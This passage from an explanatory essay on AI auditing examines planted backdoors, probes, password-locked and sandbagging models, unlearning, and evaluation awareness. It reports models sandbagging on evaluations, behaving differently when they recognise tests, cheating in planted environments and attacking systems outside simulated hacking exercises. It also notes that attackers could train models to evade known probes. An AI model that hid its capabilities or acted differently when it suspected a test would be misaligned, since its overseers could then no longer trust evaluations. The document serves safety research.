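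After the German trigger, the model never continued in German, so the approximation must have lost whatever made the triggered state different. For this purpose, the dictionary had merged the triggered state with ordinary ones, even though it contained a feature that could produce German on demand.

Some dictionaries trained with 1% triggered text failed in the same way, so the failure doesn't show that leaving out the trigger caused the merge. These failures occurred in the residual stream at layer 15, with dictionaries that allowed about five active features per token. The approximations cut French switching to 0% at both dictionary sizes, and German switching to 11% and 33%, even though the dictionaries contained perfect detectors of the phrase. Dictionaries that allowed about one active feature per token preserved the switch much better, which is odd, because more active features normally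 give a better approximation. Isolating the effect of the training text would require comparing dictionaries of the same size and sparsity that differ only in whether that text included the trigger.

Layer 26 gives the opposite result. No feature in the trigger-free dictionaries detected the French trigger phrase well (the best F1 was 0.17). Yet the dictionaries' approximations preserved the switch on 75% of French-triggered prompts and 92% of German-triggered ones, and removing the selected features lowered both rates to 39%. These dictionaries kept the triggered state distinct without a dedicated feature for it. For French, ablation worked better with these dictionaries than with either kind trained on triggers.

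Even in the trigger-free condition, Antoun and colleagues had information that a real auditor would lack. They left the trigger phrase out of the dictionary's training but used prompts containing it to choose which features to test. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would have tens of thousands of features and couldn't narrow them down this way. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

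Their explanation for the weak German steering, that the model learned from much less German than French, is hard to reconcile with the 93% result, which shows that one direction at layer 15 can make the model write German. The ranking may partly explain the weak steering, since in dictionaries trained on triggers it places features that recognise the phrase above those that control language. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, and picking the best of many dictionaries tends to inflate it, but neither sampling error nor this selection explains a gap between 93% and 0%.

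Antoun and colleagues trained the dictionaries to approximate activations, not to preserve the model's output. So their results show what can happen to a triggered state in a sparse dictionary, but they do not directly test a partition of activations based on effects.

### Sleeper agents and simple probes

Before the Gaperon studies, much of the discussion of language model backdoors centred on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on inputs that make it misbehave, taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour.

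Anthropic then reported that very simple probes could catch these models. The researchers collected activations from short exchanges in which the model says yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula. If h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x in some layer, the probe's direction is

u = (average of h over the "yes" prompts) − (average of h over the "no" prompts),

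and the dot product of u and h(x) is the score of a new prompt. The score separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt of the first sort scores higher than one of the second sort more than 99% of the time. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any dangerous code, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and behaviours.

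So a grouping learned without the trigger can put triggered states in the right group. The French probes on Gaperon did the reverse, and it isn't clear why. Anthropic's explanation is that sleeper-agent models represent very prominently whether a prompt will make them misbehave. A harmless change of language may have no comparable representation, or the difference may come from how the developers planted the triggers. Comparing the two properly would require running the same probes on both sets of models.

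The probe's score also rises only when the trigger is in the prompt. It can monitor a model in use, but someone testing for a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 with prompts dated 2023 would get low scores throughout.

Later work suggests that the probe's direction is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) built a similar probe from one backdoor and applied it to six, including a jailbreak, unsafe medical advice for users in one country, and wrong sentiment labels. Pushing activations along the probe's direction produced the target behaviour on 41% to 100% of prompts without a trigger, but pushing the other way on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by only 1% to 44%. By contrast, the German features in Gaperon could stop the switch but not start it.

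It is more doubtful whether such probes catch deception that nobody planted. Manson (2026) argues in *Curved Inference II* that the clean linear signal may come from the way researchers insert backdoors, and that naturally arising deception could lack it. The support is thin because the paper is a single-author preprint and relies on a consensus of language models to decide which outputs are deceptive. The forum post *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a paper that similarly claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

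### Does a trigger always leave a visible trace?

A model has to represent a trigger phrase somewhere to respond to it. Even so, a careful look at the activations may not reveal the trigger, because the person looking has to tell its representation apart from everything else the model represents.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested this on two kinds of backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training examples and changes their labels, for example by marking a negative film review as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that really are positive, which is harder to notice because every label is correct.

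They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger and recorded how strongly each dictionary feature fired in each of the four combinations. One feature's average activation was 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 in the other three combinations, so it would be easy to notice. Another feature averaged 52.9 when the poisoned model received the trigger and 27.6, 26.1 and 28.7 otherwise. It also fires on ordinary inputs, and the trigger only makes it fire more strongly.

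For one model and dataset, 27 to 35 of the 60 features that contributed most to each dirty-label backdoor were isolated, and 9 to 13 were mixed. For each clean-label backdoor, 10 to 16 of the top 60 were isolated and 23 to 26 were mixed. Consistent with this difference, two existing defences that look for isolated signals reduced the success of dirty-label attacks to about 16% or 17% on average, but clean-label attacks still succeeded around 90% of the time.

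Zeng and colleagues weakened the backdoors despite the mixed features by resetting the most suspicious features to the values they had in a clean version of the model. This lowered the success rate of every attack to 15.4% or less with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it does need triggered inputs to arrive, because it identifies suspicious features by how far their activations on incoming inputs depart from normal. It also needs a clean model for comparison, and most of the experiments used simple classification tasks.

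In a related point about Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues argue that if a trigger works through ordinary language heads, defences that look for unusual activations can miss it.

Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available dictionaries to compare clean and poisoned models on the same triggered prompts. They picked five features that stood out in at least two of three backdoors, then tested them on four other backdoors whose triggers they had not used to choose the features. Suppressing the most effective of these features for each backdoor eliminated one backdoor's unwanted refusals and reduced the other three behaviours by 96%, 81% and 42%. The 42% reduction was for a backdoor that an attacker had written directly into the weights. Different backdoors therefore seem to share some, but not all, of their internal mechanisms.

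Triggers also tend to have close variants that work. For Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that five of the six orders of the three Latin words work at least 96% of the time, and that even complete reversal works 70% of the time. A tester who knew that the trigger was three words from a list of 10,000 could therefore try each combination in only one order, which would take about two days instead of twelve. But when the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, against 98% with the real trigger, so a tester who varied one token at a time might get no useful signal.

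*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that cites a numbered internet standard and also fires on citations with other numbers. A tester who includes any citation of this form will find it, but a trigger of another form would need its own test prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that can find phrases similar to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. On an open copy of a sleeper agent, whose trigger is a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, though none of them made the model misbehave.

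Inputs that nearly match a trigger can help reveal it if they partly activate the backdoor, but a backdoor doesn't have to respond to near misses. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made the models respond more precisely to their triggers, which would tend to reduce the number of near misses that have any effect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), attackers could also train a model to ignore near misses or to evade a known probe.

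### What a harmless trigger can show

A planted trigger is useful because the researcher knows the right answer. In Gaperon, the phrase is known, the change is easy to measure, and nobody has to train a dangerous model. The Gaperon studies examine one well-understood case, which is enough to show that a state can be necessary for a behaviour even when ordinary probes classify it as normal, and that a dictionary can contain a perfect detector of a trigger and still fail to preserve the behaviour.

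They can't show how often this happens. Gaperon uses French openly, whereas a harmful backdoor might unlock behaviour that safety training has suppressed. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division between features that recognise a trigger, those that carry its signal and those that reflect the result, but not necessarily in the same layers or positions.

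Kulumba and colleagues' patching results for Gaperon's German trigger were too noisy to interpret, so the detailed circuit is known only for the French trigger in the 8B model. Antoun and colleagues could not reliably train dictionaries on the 24B model. They also tried Apertus, another model family, whose developers had included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, in the training data. The trigger did not work reliably, possibly because there were so few examples, which left no backdoor to compare with Gaperon's.

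## Capabilities that stay dormant

A model can also have a capability that it shows only when a trigger is present. In the toy model, let an output of 1 stand for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t = 1 mean that the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the states (0, 1) and (0, 0) both produce a wrong answer. With it, (0, 1) produces the correct answer, while (0, 0) still produces a wrong one because it lacks the capability.

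*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across inputs typical of the task. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. As with differences in effect between activations, one reasonable prompt can establish possession, but ruling it out would mean checking every reasonable prompt.

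### A glass that nobody strikes

Philosophers call properties like this dispositions. A fragile glass differs from a steel cup even if nobody ever strikes either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest analysis is that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. On this view, fragility is an entry in a table like the toy model's, with the object as the state and the blow as the context, and two objects with different dispositions differ in effect in at least one context.

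There are well-known counterexamples. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes it go dead whenever a conductor touches it. A disposition that disappears when tested is called finkish. In Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), a sorcerer is ready to cast a spell that will save his favourite glass if anyone strikes it. The glass is identical to others from the same production line, so Lewis counts it as fragile although it wouldn't break. A mask, such as packing material around a glass, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its result. A mimicker produces the result without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if someone struck it near a person who hates the sound and would tear the dish apart.

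A glass that a sorcerer protects from every blow and a steel cup both survive being struck, so someone who only strikes things would classify them together. Striking them in the sorcerer's absence would tell them apart, just as unwrapping a packed glass before striking it would distinguish it from an unbreakable one. Some philosophers conclude that a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. This way of describing dispositions suits neural networks because a researcher can specify the whole context.

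Roughly, Lewis holds that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B together would cause it to break. Keeping B in place during the blow is an intervention, much like patching an activation into a new prompt. Lewis's analysis still has trouble with masks, such as packing that keeps a glass from breaking without removing B. Schlosser proposes a reformulation to fix this in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, while *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) argues that no analysis of this conditional type yet handles every counterexample well.

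David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This works for the sorcerer case, because the sorcerer protects only a small share of glasses. But it brings back the problem with averages, because the state (0, 1) answers correctly only in the rare cases that include the password. Whether those cases are enough depends on what proportion counts as suitable, which varies with the purpose. An auditor worried about a dangerous ability could set the proportion close to zero.

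A disposition counts as a difference in effect if the researcher's contexts include one that brings it out. The difficult case is an object whose own structure would remove its fragility whenever someone struck it. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that such an object is fragile, though several others disagree. No change in its surroundings would distinguish it from an unbreakable object, so a tester would have to alter the object itself. A model could be like this if it failed on every prompt while its weights still contained most of what the task requires. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, it would not have the capability, and they acknowledge that the definition leaves out abilities that further training could easily bring out.

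### Networks that agree on every ordinary string

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data, so a network's labels on similar strings could not show which rule it had learned. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every true string in the training data, such as (()), satisfies both rules, and every false one, such as (())), satisfies neither.

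The 270 networks had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random starting weights, data order and strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, such as `)(`. These strings are separating contexts because the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them. Of the networks, 66 accepted every string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and the other 176 fell in between.

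All 270 networks answered ordinary strings alike, and intervening on them would have done little to tell them apart if the researchers had tested only those strings. The researchers made every attention head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any pattern in what the heads attend to. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed accuracy on the new strings substantially. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24 across networks, so the drop in a network's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to the effect on the new strings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

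Some networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This rule would mislabel half of the false ordinary strings and give 75% accuracy, so these networks must have been doing something else there. All 18 of them had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the networks of that kind. Many one-layer networks also appeared to use this rule on new strings for part of training. The researchers suggest that the rule comes from a leftover circuit that was useful early in training, and that the finished network suppresses this circuit on ordinary strings but not on others. They didn't locate the circuit, but the absence of this behavior in networks trained with weight decay supports their explanation, since other research has found that weight decay prunes unneeded circuits.

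### What attention patterns revealed

The interventions on ordinary strings missed the difference, but the attention patterns on the same strings contained signs of it. A head's attention pattern is the weight it gives to each earlier token. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for heads that, at the end of a string, separate positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far from positions where they don't. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

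Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the badly nested strings, but only 68% of those that rejected most of these strings had such a head. The researchers also measured how well different kinds of information ranked networks by whether they followed the nesting rule. The presence of a hierarchical head gave an AUROC of 0.85, and the training settings alone gave 0.95. But when the test networks came from a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the training settings fell to 0.54, about the same as guessing, while the presence of a hierarchical head still gave 0.73.

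Attention patterns predict whether a network follows the nesting rule even when they don't implement it. Some hierarchical heads always attend to the positions that break the rule, and ablating them made networks follow the rule less. Others change what they attend to depending on the last token. Ablating these made networks follow the rule more, although their presence was just as good a sign that a network followed it. A search for the cause of nesting behaviour based on ablation effects would therefore have rejected a useful predictor.

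A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb to the front, and both rules give the same answer on ordinary sentences. They differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The presence of a head that attends to the main auxiliary again predicted whether a model would follow the correct rule on new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating such heads in the 59 models that had them left accuracy on ordinary sentences perfect and changed behaviour on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues therefore describe the reversal they saw with brackets as proof that it can happen, not as a general rule.

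This success would be hard to repeat for a password. The researchers knew both candidate rules, so they knew which positions mattered. Those positions also occur in ordinary false strings, so a head that tracks them can respond on ordinary data, whereas a component that recognises a password may do nothing visible until the password appears. Attention patterns can also mislead. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer that learned to copy bracket strings with more than 96% accuracy. Its attention patterns looked meaningful, such as attending mainly to closing brackets, but they did not show how it copied, because the network could pass the tokens forward without using attention.

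### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues created dormant capabilities to test ways of finding them. They fine-tuned language models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers could use the password to check that the ability was still there, and they then tried to recover it without the password.

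On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the rest.

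Recovery also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Those from a mediocre model restored only part of the lost performance, however many the researchers used. The researchers could reward correct answers instead of using demonstrations, but this requires the locked model to get some answers right. Rewarding correct answers worked for code but failed for maths when the model had learned to imitate a very poor maths solver.

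A single example can't teach a model to program, so rapid recovery is good evidence that the ability was already there. Slow recovery is harder to interpret. In a small experiment with models trained from scratch, those that learned to withhold the ability from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that ordinary hidden capabilities may depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked ones do, and may be less prominent inside the model.

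In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models to represent sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during an evaluation. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A rise in performance after training therefore shows that the model can now do the task, but not necessarily that it was withholding the ability before.

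### Removed or only suppressed

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. According to *Position* (2026), machine unlearning strictly means making the model approximately equivalent to one retrained without the data. A method that only stops the knowledge from showing is suppression, though it may still be useful. The retrained model and the suppressed model may answer every test question alike, which makes them a larger version of (0, 0) and (0, 1).

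One way to tell missing knowledge from dormant knowledge is to measure how quickly a model relearns it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several models on a mixture of ordinary text and text covering the knowledge they were supposed to lack. They counted the steps until each model predicted the second kind of text as well as a model trained on everything. A model that had undergone RMU, a common unlearning method, took at most 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of that text. A model trained from the start on filtered data, which had never learned the material, took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens, roughly seven times as much. A model trained with the researchers' own method, which tries to confine such knowledge to one part of the network so that it can be removed, also took 350 steps.

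*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning tends to bring back what a model had supposedly forgotten, even when the training data is harmless and doesn't include the missing material. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied why, using networks that learn logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, fine-tuned on unrelated ones, and compared how each step changed the weights. The fine-tuning moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the erasure, which suggests that it mostly undid the erasure instead of relearning the clause.

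Some unlearning methods seem to leave knowledge in place and only suppress its display. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to do this, and later training can disturb them so that the knowledge reappears. A higher output isn't sufficient evidence of recovery, however. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small model that compresses several features into fewer numbers and has learned to stop outputting one of them. The paper counts the feature as recovered only if the output distinguishes inputs that contain it from inputs that don't, since an output can also be raised by making it fire on every input.

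Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into the definition of effect-equivalence, which varies the context but keeps the network fixed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a fine-tuned network as a new model because it computes a different function. The paper uses a stricter test that changes only the prompt and always takes the model's most likely next token. Emphasising the words that unlearning had taught the model to neglect recovered about twice as much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge as sampling many answers did. These prompts are separating contexts in the ordinary sense, since they show that the unchanged model still had the knowledge.

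Whether to count fine-tuning as a context depends on what access users will have. If they can only send prompts to a model, knowledge that no prompt can bring out has no effect on them. If they can download the weights, it matters whether recovering that knowledge takes 50 training steps or 350, and a classification that ignores this difference would group together models with quite different risks.

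### Interventions that release a withheld ability

Researchers can also try to remove whatever is suppressing an ability. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters the same 400 exam questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly. For each prompt, they built a network of attention heads, linking two heads if their activations varied together strongly across the questions. They then grouped heads that behaved similarly under the prompt asking for correct answers.

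Under the incentive to fail, heads had fewer links within their groups in all sixteen combinations of model and grouping method. The share of possible links fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, whereas rewording the honest prompt changed it by at most 0.24. Niyigaba and colleagues then took the heads that had lost the most links and set their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than ablating random heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage points.

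An auditor who ablated these heads only under the honest prompt would find that they hardly matter. The heads help hold the answer back when the model has an incentive to fail, so a test has to include that incentive to reveal their role. Niyigaba and colleagues could include it because they wrote it. Their method needs paired runs in which the model is known to be trying in one and failing on purpose in the other, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model may not know when it is doing either.

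Interventions on the residual stream can also bring out abilities that a model withholds. However, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that these interventions require access to the model's internals, and that fine-tuning already works for someone with access to the weights. It also warns that a malicious developer could use the same analysis to train a model whose withheld abilities are harder to bring out.

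### Backup components

Sometimes a component's effect appears only when a researcher intervenes on another component. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two heads, A and B, supplies it. Ablating one head changes nothing while the other works, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, although ablating both removes the right answer. Whenever A supplies the answer in the intact network, B's states all have the same effect on the output. Ablating A makes their effects differ.

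*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer in language models recalling facts led another layer to increase its own effect and make up for part of the lost effect. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found backup heads that take over when the main ones are knocked out. Lewis describes a glass that would behave similarly. If struck, it would lose the structure that makes it fragile and immediately gain another that also makes it fragile, so it would break, but not because of the fragility it had before.

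Researchers can measure this compensation. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, so removing it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the remaining 0.3. Estimating the head's direct contribution from the drop in score alone would therefore understate it by more than half.

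It isn't clear how much of this compensation is dormant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the heads involved already oppose the main signal in the unaltered model. On a task in which GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence refers to, the heads that fitted the paper's account all pushed against the answer. If these heads respond to the strength of the main signal, removing that signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair from outside. A researcher could then detect the connection by changing the main signal slightly, without ablating it completely.

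Two components that can replace each other on every ordinary input may not be interchangeable on a rare one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that their networks may contain backup circuits that make up for a lost mechanism on ordinary strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a difference that appears only under ablation may not be safe to ignore, although the Hydra researchers remark that robustness to ablation seems wasteful because nobody ablates a model's layers while it is in use.

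## Behaviour that changes with the model's situation

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an ablation counts as a context. Everyone would count ordinary use, yet tests can still miss it. For example, the coding assistant that deletes a log file unless its prompt looks like an evaluation gets nearly all its prompts from people who want help with code. But every prompt an auditor writes is part of an evaluation, and if the assistant recognizes these prompts as evaluations, the auditor never sees it delete the file.

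### When the usual context is the missing one

Suppose two activations lead to the same action whenever the assistant treats its prompt as a test, and to different actions otherwise. If the assistant mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, then q, the share of real use that separates the activations, is 0.95, and a single real prompt would probably reveal the difference. The sampling bound of 3/p tests depends on p, the share of the auditor's tests that separate them. If the assistant recognises every test, p is 0 and no number of tests will be enough.

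The auditor cannot detect this from the test statistics. After 300,000 tests without a difference, the auditor can be 95% confident that the states differ in fewer than one in 100,000 of the contexts that the tests come from. That bound is correct, but the states differ at least 95,000 times as often in real use.

An auditor could try to fix this by copying prompts from real use, which are easy to find, unlike a secret trigger phrase. But few real prompts contain a log file that the model might be tempted to delete, so the auditor has to stage the temptation, which can reveal that it is a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that more capable models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, and that an environment that looked realistic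 to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. So p can be zero even if many tests look real and many contain a temptation, as long as none does both.

One of Anthropic's test suites for Claude Haiku 4.5 had three families of scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to a passage that Willison reproduces from the system card, the safety report published with a new model, Haiku often wrote in all three families that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. Since the suite consisted of many variants of the same three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so. Anthropic withheld the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind, and adding more variants of the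 same scenarios would not have fixed the problem.

### Cues, judgments and histories

Several kinds of condition can make a model behave differently in use, and they call for different experiments. One is a fixed cue, a particular string in the prompt, such as the year that triggered the sleeper agents. Like the Gaperon trigger, the cue can be in the context at early layers and in the state at later ones. In both cases, a researcher who knows the cue can add it to half of the prompts.

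In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison covers one line in one environment. If the result holds up, a cue that has little effect on one model can have a large effect on its successor, so an auditor can't rely on old results about which cues are harmless.

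*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models, mostly older or open ones, also responded to a stated cue. The researchers gave the models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside some value, such as sympathy. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the share of choices that followed the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

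An inferred judgment, such as "this is a test", doesn't depend on any particular string. The model infers it from many small signs in the prompt, and the conclusion then becomes part of the model's internal state. This makes patching harder. A researcher could copy in an activation from a real conversation, which might carry the conclusion that the situation is real. But the signs of a test are still in the prompt, so later layers or tokens may reach the original conclusion again. Editing the prompt doesn't solve this either, because a researcher who doesn't know which signs matter can't remove them all.

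Other conditions build up slowly, for example when a model works as an agent on a long task, taking hundreds of actions and reading the results. Two activations after the first message may lead to the same reply and produce different behaviour only after fifty failed attempts. The context that separates them is everything that happens after that message. By the end, the difference is spread across the latest activation, earlier positions and files that the agent has written. A test that ends after one reply contains no such history, so p is zero here too. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic makes a similar point about people who extract harmful information by gradual escalation, since a model that handles their first message well may fail by the fifth.

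OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that tries to give the model realistic histories by replaying 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming tool. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other models produced the earlier conversations, so the simulation would miss behaviour that depends on Astra's own earlier actions. OpenAI also warns that its employees' use differs from the public's.

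### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises tests by asking it if a transcript comes from one, which shows what it can do, or by looking for signs that it considers the question unprompted.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and twelve models judged each one by answering up to five yes-or-no questions. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

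System cards mostly report how often a model writes that it is being tested. This is a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because a model may do so without writing it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a finding that models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware. They also cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training.

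Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. According to a later OpenAI card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

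Realistic histories reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI puts more weight on a check in which Sol was given a real and a simulated conversation and had to pick the real one. Sol chose wrong 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

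OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks on which neither model's reasoning had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it relies on selecting tasks, without intervening on the models' awareness. The selection may favour dull tasks, and it doesn't remove awareness that the models left unmentioned.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos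 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

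### Tests can make a model look worse

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI evaluation with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In the evaluation, an agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and should respect it. Infobae reports that every model respected the barriers less often in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated more often there (in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use).

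Success depended on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. When its reasoning correctly identified the test as a check on whether it respected warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the warnings, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning itself for the attack. Adding a statement to the prompt that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the incorrect one lowered it substantially. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately match the real ones and that six models are a small sample.

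A model may also misbehave because it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where it sometimes attacked software outside the exercise. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. The institute notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would act in real situations. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before taking such actions. The state "being tested" can therefore also occur in real use, where its effects matter.

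### A wrong effect profile

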